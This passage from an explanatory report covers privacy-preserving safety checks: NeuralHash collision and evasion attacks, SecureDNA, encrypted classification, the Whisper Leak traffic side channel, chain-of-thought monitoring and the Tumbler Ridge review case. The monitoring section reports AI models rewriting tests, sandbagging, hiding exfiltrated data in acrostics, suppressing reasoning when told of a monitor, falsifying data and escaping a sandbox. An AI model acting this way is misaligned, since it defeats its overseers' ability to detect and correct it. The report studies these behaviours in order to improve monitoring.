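The other main objection was that different images can have matching fingerprints. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and built a stand-in list from 20,580 pictures of dogs. They then tried to alter 10,000 unrelated images so that each one's fingerprint matched an entry on the list. They succeeded with about 90% of the images, often with hardly visible changes. An attacker could send such pictures to an innocent person or flood Apple's reviewers with false alarms.

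Framing someone would still have been hard, because the attacker would have needed to plant at least 30 pictures that also got past the second fingerprint check and a human reviewer. Evasion is the more serious weakness. Struppek and colleagues could also alter a picture so that it no longer matched, and the later checks would not have caught this because Apple would never have opened a voucher without a match.

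*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), however, argues that the privacy risk of on-device scanning is "likely manageable in the majority of cases", depending on the service.

Apple gave up the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for the scan, Apple (2023) wrote that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. Apple argued that searching for one kind of content could create demand for searches of other kinds and of encrypted messages. Critics had made essentially the same argument about the list, and Apple had claimed two years earlier to have answered it. Apple also mentioned parents whom other platforms had wrongly flagged over pictures of their babies. This is a weaker argument against Apple's plan, because a parent's new photo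 would not be on any list.

Victims whose images circulated on iCloud then sued Apple for not scanning. The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the case on 13 July 2026. She held that Section 230 protected Apple and that any change would have to come from Congress. Section 230 is the American law that shields online services from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs were considering an appeal, and West Virginia has brought a similar suit.

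Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that a tool that detects abuse images "must review" them. She was deciding who is liable for users' content, not whether matching invades privacy, but her wording is in tension with the claim that comparing fingerprints involves no reading.

### How SecureDNA screens an order

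Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised manufacturers, and someone could order parts of a dangerous virus this way. When checking an order, a manufacturer has to protect both the sequence, which may be the customer's trade secret, and the complete list of hazards, which could help an attacker choose a weapon or avoid detection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe how SecureDNA protects both in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

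The manufacturer's software first splits the order into every possible window of 30 or 42 bases, the letters of DNA. An order of 1,000 bases has 971 overlapping windows of 30. It also translates the order into protein fragments of 20 amino acids.

Sending ordinary hashes of these windows to a central list would not be private. Anyone who received them could hash every published virus genome and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that depends on a secret key k, which no single machine holds. For a window x, the calculation runs as follows:

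1. The manufacturer's software converts x into a number-like object M(x), chooses a random number β, and sends M(x)^β to several key servers. Without β, the servers cannot work back to x.
2. Each server raises what it received to a power based on its share of k and returns the result.
3. The manufacturer's software multiplies the replies together, which gives M(x)^(βk). It then removes β by raising this to the power 1/β, which leaves M(x)^k.
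4. It sends M(x)^k to a database server, which compares it with hazard windows that have gone through the same calculation.

The arithmetic uses a mathematical group where raising an element to a power is easy but working out the exponent from the result is practically impossible. The manufacturer therefore gets the finished hash without learning the exponent k.

The shares of k are points on a curve. Baum and colleagues illustrate the design with five servers, any three of which are enough. The curve is then a parabola whose height at zero is k. Three points determine the parabola, but two are equally consistent with every possible value of k. The servers replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between one replacement and the next. The servers also limit how many windows each customer can submit, so nobody can test the list with millions of guesses.

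| Party | What it holds | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The order in readable form | The verdict, and details of any match with a publicly known hazard |
| Key servers | One share of the key each | Nothing about the sequence |
| Database server | Hashes of hazard windows | The order's length, overlaps with other orders, and which hashes matched |

The privacy is therefore very strong but not absolute. The manufacturer still reads the order, because it has to make the DNA. If a laboratory uses its own desktop synthesiser, no outside company needs to see the sequence.

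### SecureDNA's accuracy and use

Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 real orders for genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million base pairs, from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the genes. They investigated the matches and found no random false alarms, meaning that every denied gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. Almost two-fifths of the denied genes came from relatives, nearly all of which cause disease in people or animals.

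This standard differs from the one for chatbots because the system identifies dangerous DNA and doesn't try to identify dangerous customers. Most people who order such DNA are presumably vaccine developers and other researchers. A laboratory with permission to work on a pathogen can attach a digital certificate from its biosafety officer, and the system then allows the order. The researchers estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be denied, few enough for people to handle the exceptions.

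The SecureDNA Foundation launched its DNA screening system in late 2022, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025). Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Baum and colleagues calculate that $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the world's DNA synthesis for five years. But the foundation is still pushing for laws to make screening universal. Until then, an attacker can order from a manufacturer that does not screen or buy a synthesiser for less than $50,000.

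A list also becomes less useful as biologists learn to design new sequences. SecureDNA's list already contains many predicted variants of each hazard, including versions of the 42-base windows with a single base changed. But software may eventually design a protein that does the same harm as a listed hazard but shares no window with the list. Baum and colleagues expect this to undermine screening gradually. They suggest that design tools should log dangerous designs so that SecureDNA can add them to its list.

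### Why text needs a model

Chatbots already present the problem that Baum and colleagues expect for DNA. If someone asks a model how to make a toxic gas, the answer will probably be new text, so no list contains its fingerprint. A provider could cut answers into ten-word windows and compare them with known weapons manuals, but this would catch only copied passages and miss paraphrases. If 20 words in a passage each have one suitable synonym, the passage has more than a million versions.

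Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio uses to group its summaries, would handle paraphrases better, much as NeuralHash handles cropped photos. But a language model has to process the text to produce the embeddings, and the comparison would make the same kinds of mistakes as a classifier. The customer's own computer could compute the embeddings, compare them and send only the score, but a dishonest customer could alter the software, just as a determined criminal might have altered the scanning software on an iPhone.

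The remaining possibility is to run the classifier on text that stays encrypted. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. It handles addition and multiplication well, but language models also use other functions, which the system has to approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications. Each step adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and removing it during a long calculation takes a lot of extra computation.

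According to *EncFormer* (2026), researchers have tried three approaches. Systems that use only homomorphic encryption can run the calculation without the two sides exchanging data, but they require a great deal of slow computation. Secure multi-party computation handles the difficult functions accurately but requires the two sides to exchange data repeatedly. Hybrids divide the work between the two methods and have to keep converting data between their formats.

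All three remain slow. *MOAI* (2026) reports that running BERT, a small language model by current standards, on a text of up to 128 tokens (about 100 words) takes 2.36 minutes on a graphics chip or 9.6 minutes on an ordinary processor. These times are averages over a batch of 256 texts, and the whole batch takes about ten hours on the graphics chip. At that rate, a provider with 10 million such texts a day would need roughly 16,400 graphics chips running around the clock.

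Longer texts take more time to screen. *FESC* (2026) describes a hybrid system that classifies an encrypted document of 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one graphics chip. It replaces the usual Transformer design with one whose computation grows more slowly with text length. An encrypted Transformer called AEGIS took 83.9 minutes on four chips. At FESC's speed, screening 10 million such documents a day would require about 540,000 chips.

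Even with faster methods, an AI provider would face two problems. First, the customer normally holds the key, so the provider cannot read the classifier's encrypted result without the customer's help or a further protocol. Second, the chatbot also has to process the prompt. Its model is much larger than the classifier, so running it under encryption would take far more computation. If the chatbot works on readable text instead, encrypting the text only for the safety check achieves little. For now, isolated hardware of the kind OpenAI is testing is much more practical. Homomorphic screening would make more sense for a service that stores or forwards text without needing to read it.

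### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of a chat but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, often one token at a time. The usual encryption for web traffic adds a fixed amount of data to each piece, so a longer token makes a larger packet. This pattern is visible to anyone on the route, including an internet provider, a government or another person on a café's Wi-Fi.

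In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested how much this pattern reveals. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to 28 models 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the packet sizes and timing of the encrypted answers. The final test used versions of the question that were not in the training data.

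They scored each classifier by its average precision across all levels of recall, where 100% is perfect. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between about 71% and 84%.

Few people ask about money laundering in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated precision with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision.

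The test was too small to establish that. For four of these models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% if the eavesdropper tries to find half of the conversations. The test included some 2,300 harmless questions, a fifth of the total, and a single false alarm among them would produce exactly this drop. A precision of 100% means only that no false alarm occurred in the test. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about these projections.

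The narrow topic may also have made the attack easier. The target questions were all variations on one question and probably received similar answers, while the other questions ranged from rainbows to coding courses. Questions about money laundering would be harder to pick out from other questions about financial crime. But a real eavesdropper could improve the attack by collecting more training data and watching the same person over many conversations.

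McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer to disguise the piece's size. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, the added text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this is probably enough to make the current attack impractical, though later methods may do better.

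Providers can also send several tokens together, which removed most of the risk for most models but worked poorly on GPT-4o mini. Inserting fake packets helps but doubles or triples the traffic.

The leak matters for private AI services because isolating the hardware does not by itself change the size or timing of the packets it sends. The provider's network equipment could record the packet sizes and timing of an answer that its staff cannot decrypt. A contract that lets a provider keep metadata after deleting the text should therefore specify whether the metadata includes these.

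## Reading a model's reasoning: chain-of-thought monitoring

The checks described so far are meant to detect people who misuse a model. But a model working as an agent, running programs and changing files on its own, can also misbehave when its user has asked for nothing wrong. Suppose the chemical manufacturer tells an agent to repair a program that compares solvent readings with legal limits. One of the program's tests keeps failing. The agent could find the fault, or it could rewrite the test so that it always passes and then report success. A reasoning model may write down such a plan before it changes any files, and chain-of-thought monitoring is meant to catch the plan in that written reasoning.

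### How the monitor works

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, together with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. The monitor is typically a second language model with instructions on what to look for.

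OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released on 3 September, compares three kinds of monitor that differ in what they are given. A reasoning-only monitor gets the prompt and the chain of thought. In the manufacturer's case, it might find a sentence such as "The fault is hard to locate, so I'll change the test." An action-only monitor gets the prompt, the agent's commands and their results, and the final answer. It would find an edited test file and a message that all tests pass. A full-context monitor gets everything, and is the kind OpenAI uses in practice.

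All three monitors process the customer's prompt, so software reads the content in each case. Withholding the reasoning from the monitor would do little to protect the manufacturer's privacy, because an action-only monitor still processes every file the agent opens.

OpenAI's system works in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first check the model's activations for patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should review it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff halt the process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI first used these arrangements internally. Since Astra's release, it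 has run a similar system wherever customers let the model use tools, which would include the manufacturer's agent.

Two incidents provide some evidence that the internal system works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was a rather easy test, because the designers had already studied the incident. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system, now running live, flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how much the system misses.

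### Reasoning compared with actions

In early 2025, OpenAI tested chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to detect cheating. According to BGR's *Frontier AI like o3-mini can cheat to achieve goals*, the company gave reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini hard tasks, mostly in programming, and used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to read their chains of thought. The reasoning models sometimes looked for a loophole instead of solving the task, and they often wrote this plainly, in phrases such as "Let's hack."

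A monitor that sees only the code must work out whether an odd change is a trick or an honest mistake, and that can be as hard as the task itself. One sentence in the chain of thought is often enough to tell, which is why a weaker model could supervise stronger ones.

Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers published a broader set of tests for what the company calls monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In each test, one model does a task and a second model answers a question about what the first one did. The tests fall into three groups:

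- **Intervention.** The researchers run the same question with and without a change, such as an added hint. The monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few possible solutions, for example a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the code exploits a flaw in the test.

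The score combines two of the numbers introduced at the beginning:

score = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25, and one with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.72.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions. Scores also generally rose with the length of the reasoning. A model that works through a problem in 5,000 words has more chances to mention the hint than one that uses 50. A developer can therefore make a model somewhat easier to monitor by letting it reason for longer, but its answers will be slower and more expensive.

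The score is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to false alarms in real use, where serious misconduct is rare. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own employees, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600. Serious misconduct includes deleting cloud data without asking and switching off monitoring. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, which would barely lower the score, would have raised about 540 false alarms on the same tasks.

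### The fall with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules.

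Astra had no such instruction in the monitorability tests, but it still did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often leave out evidence the monitor needs. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length.

In a few tests, the gap did not close. One test adds a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Another test uses coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was getting around a restriction.

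Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this did not always mean that Astra was more open. In some tests, Astra's final answers were more open about the hint that had influenced them. In another, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI concludes that Astra intended to hide the violation just as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and scored better on this test because it was worse at hiding it.

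The fall in monitorability also makes it harder to assess OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better. In the simulation with employees' tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, so a model that writes less about its intentions might get fewer flags for the same conduct. The improvement is probably real, because tests that check the models' actions show it too. In one, OpenAI planted a decoy server near a very difficult hacking exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none. It is harder to say how much of the drop in flags reflects better behaviour.

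OpenAI had earlier treated models' poor control over their reasoning as a safeguard, and titled an article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Researchers measure this control by giving a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a history question, its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered the question correctly.

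A model that can control how it writes its reasoning does not necessarily evade a monitor. Reasoning in lower case, for instance, leaves the content just as readable. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares this control with monitorability across 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on the kind of instruction and the kind of monitorability test.

The more worrying change may be how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave it competition mathematics problems and allowed no chain of thought. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty that AISI equates to 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI has no plans to sell a version with reasoning switched off, but a model that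 can do this much mathematics without written reasoning can presumably plan some misconduct without it too.

Astra also wrote less when it knew about the monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server and ran a monitor that read only its reasoning, which caught every successful attack. The researchers then told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything. The monitor then caught a substantially smaller share of successful attacks, and in some of them Astra wrote no reasoning.

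Astra can leave reasoning out, but it apparently can't disguise reasoning that it needs. OpenAI also asked Astra to secretly solve long mathematics problems while it did programming work, and chose problems that Astra could not solve without reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time.

Outside experts also worried about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These send data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model does more computation for each word it writes. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design did not cause the increase in control. Several of the experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former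 OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

### Keeping the grader blind

Developers could accidentally make all this worse during reinforcement learning. In this process, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The harm could come from a seemingly natural step, letting the grader read the chain of thought and subtract points when the model plans to cheat.

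Suppose a grader gives a model 1 point for passing a test and deducts 1 point if the model's reasoning admits to cheating. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and cheating always passes.

| Behaviour | Average score if the grader reads the reasoning | Average score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 0 | 1 |
| Cheating, with nothing written down | 1 | 1 |

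If the grader reads a model's reasoning during training, the model scores best by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning, so training pushes it to do that. OpenAI found in 2025 that models trained under this pressure learned to hide their intention to cheat. A model whose reasoning isn't graded may cheat just as much, but it gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI published training guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To reduce cheating, OpenAI recommends cleaning up the training tasks and having graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders can judge those attempts by what the model did.

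The monitor therefore reads the reasoning, but the software that sets the rewards does not. This limit preserves the reasoning as evidence. It does not protect the manufacturer's privacy, unlike the limits on reading in the other cases in this report, which protect the customer.

The rule is easy to break by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reviewed the company's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with its analysis (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*). OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning, and is still investigating why the model's control over that reasoning rose during training.

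Hiding the reasoning from the grader also leaves some indirect pressure on it. If a developer changes the training every time the monitor raises an alarm and keeps the version that triggers the fewest alarms, it selects for reasoning that the monitor fails to flag as well as for good behaviour. This pressure is much weaker than that of a penalty on every attempt, but it is hard to avoid entirely because a monitor is of little use to a developer that never acts on its alarms.

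Faulty rewards can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to cheat in most attempts. Their reasoning either read as if they were following the instructions or shrank to short, uninformative phrases. A stronger monitor doesn't help much when the evidence isn't in the text. Replacing a weak monitor with a far stronger one raised two monitorability scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

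### What a monitor can use without the reasoning

If models stop writing useful reasoning, or a contract forbids reading it, the monitor can still use the agent's actions. How much recall it loses depends on the kind of misconduct. OpenAI's tests on Astra include two very different kinds. On OpenAI's instructions, the model attacked the decoy server in one and sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities, in the other.

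| Astra's misconduct | Recall, reasoning only | Recall, full context |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the decoy, monitor not mentioned | 100% | 100% |
| Attacking the decoy, told of the monitor | Substantially lower | 100% |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions, told to hide it | Below 11% | Close to zero |
| Sandbagging on coding tasks, told to hide it | Zero | 2.1% |

The actions alone were enough to detect the attacks on the decoy. The full-context monitor caught even those that came with no reasoning. OpenAI expects that actions will also be enough to detect many highly destructive acts.

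Sandbagging on a multiple-choice question leaves no such trace, because the only action is giving a wrong letter, and a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest one. Unless the reasoning reveals the sandbagging, the monitor has almost no evidence of it. A reasoning-only monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging on these questions, even when the model was instructed to hide it, so almost all of that recall depended on the model's inability to keep its plan out of its reasoning. The two columns are not strictly comparable for sandbagging, because the reasoning-only monitor was looking for it specifically, while the full-context figures come from the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system.

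The manufacturer's agent falls somewhere between these cases. An action-only monitor would detect that the agent edited the test, but programmers often edit tests for good reasons. The monitor might have to analyze the program to identify this edit as cheating.

A provider can measure the length and timing of a model's reasoning without reading it. It could count tokens to detect when a model writes no reasoning for a hard task, which is odd at a setting that allows a great deal. This would be a weak warning sign because Astra often writes short or empty chains of thought when nothing is wrong, so most flagged cases would be ordinary work. Timing adds little, because a model that writes less also finishes sooner.

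Probes are the more promising substitute for reading the reasoning, because they use the model's activations and don't need it to write anything down. OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring. But to train a probe for sandbagging, a developer would need examples of models that were really underperforming on purpose, and a model that does so because a researcher asked may have different activations.

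### Who may read the reasoning

OpenAI's software reads Astra's raw chain of thought, but customers receive summaries at most. AISI found that the interface for ordinary users did not deliver these summaries consistently, and that up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. It warned that such gaps could undermine monitoring that relies on them. A manufacturer monitoring its own agent would then have to rely mostly on the agent's actions.

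Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI agrees not to store an agent's reasoning, but the agent may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task. OpenAI therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer. The customer's software sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI's machines decrypt it. If the agent damages a file, the customer's security team may have the complete explanation on its own disk but cannot read it.

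Outside evaluators need the raw text to catch misconduct and also to see whether a model suspects it is being tested. Models often do, and some write this down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before release and could see its chain of thought on two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of all samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Without the chain of thought, it could easily have drawn a more favourable conclusion. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

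OpenAI has since given some evaluators more access. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work with internal code, documents and some of the technical staff. Both researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

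In November OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. The claims it will assess include that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion and that training did not encourage such attempts. Apollo will get selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of changes to the training, which should help it check whether the graders were blind. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

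Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection is fair. Chains of thought can reveal how a model works, so a company could plausibly cite either reason to withhold them, even though they are the text evaluators most need. Still, Apollo has the right to report what it could not assess, which makes it harder for OpenAI to withhold material quietly than it was in the summer pilot.

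Access does not guarantee that a person reads much. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

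## Human review after a flag: Azure, ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

At Microsoft and OpenAI, employees can read customers' text after software has flagged it. Microsoft's reviewers help decide whether to warn or suspend a business customer. After a ChatGPT review, OpenAI can also contact the police. In June 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed the account of a user who had discussed gun violence, and the company banned the account without telling the police. In February 2026, the same user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

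### Microsoft's monitoring, stage by stage

Microsoft's abuse monitoring for OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud platform, starts with classifiers that sort harmful content into categories and give it a severity level. A second stage looks for patterns in a customer's traffic. Microsoft says this stage considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the user seems to intend it. A hundred reworded requests for the same nerve agent would add far more to such a pattern than one high-scoring solvent report from the German chemical manufacturer. But the classifier's flag alone can be enough to put that report into the sample for review.

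A language model usually does the review, an arrangement Microsoft first documented in November 2024. A person may take over if the model's confidence is too low in a complex case, or if automated review is unavailable. If the service runs in the European Economic Area, as the manufacturer's presumably does, the human reviewer works there too. The reviewer opens the text on a specially secured workstation and confirms or corrects the flag under written guidelines.

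This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it limits what Microsoft can learn from their corrections, because they mostly see cases in which the model had low confidence. If the model is wrong about the solvent report but has high confidence, no one may notice unless the manufacturer complains.

If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. In severe or recurring cases Microsoft may skip that step and suspend or end the customer's access.

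To apply for modified abuse monitoring, which opts them out of storage and human review, customers must be managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Microsoft may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. A small law firm that signed up online may therefore be unable to apply, even if it has good reason to keep people from reading its prompts.

An approved customer can check the ContentLogging setting, which is "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off, but still has to trust Microsoft to report accurately on its own system. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, and advises these customers to be ready to answer its notices to avoid an interruption. The manufacturer would therefore gain privacy but may have to explain the solvent report to Microsoft.

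### Threats on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in mental distress, describes how the company handles threats. When its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team trained on the company's rules reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police.

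OpenAI trained the model to point users at risk of self-harm to crisis lines. It did not refer these cases to police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions." That reason is a little odd, because threats against others are made in the same private chats. A better reason is that a threat to others endangers someone who knows nothing about it, while a police visit may make things worse for a suicidal person.

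By April 2026, OpenAI could also alert a teenager's parent, without showing them the conversation, if their accounts were linked and both software and human reviewers saw signs of acute distress. It planned to let adults name a trusted contact for similar alerts.

The 2025 post angered many people. Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Critics said that someone could impersonate an enemy and type threats to send armed police to that person's home, and that police often handle mental health crises badly. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who write about crimes as part of their job. Reporting users was also hard to reconcile with chief executive Sam Altman's recent call for chats to be as private as a talk with a doctor or lawyer.

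The heise online article *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether OpenAI would inform the police in the user's location or in its own. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, thought the policy was the predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did.

### The flagged account

None of these critics knew that OpenAI had faced such a decision two months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral to the police.

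On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. British Columbia's government complains that OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously planned meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. According to Seek Your Sounds, the province says OpenAI asked for an RCMP contact a day later.

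After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and reported that to the police too. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her. The ban may have made her harder to monitor, because it moved her to an account that OpenAI had not connected with the first.

OpenAI acknowledges that it considered a referral in June 2025, but accounts differ on how many of its staff supported one. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to The Standard. The mother of an injured girl has said that 12 employees wanted to contact the authorities. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI refer to two reviewers who thought the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge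 to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The number affects whether the leaders appear to have overruled a consensus or sided with the majority.

According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs also claim that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that leaders vetoed the safety team's recommendation, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable mistake, because OpenAI is trying to keep the thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT sealed.

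### What OpenAI changed and what Canada demanded

In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, means and timing, because a user may be close to violence without having told ChatGPT all three. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's first account to the police. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

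O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February. If the looser criteria were already in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned earlier, and by its own reckoning would have reported this one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for such a review in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess whether to refer any message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP, which a company can do only if it still has the text.

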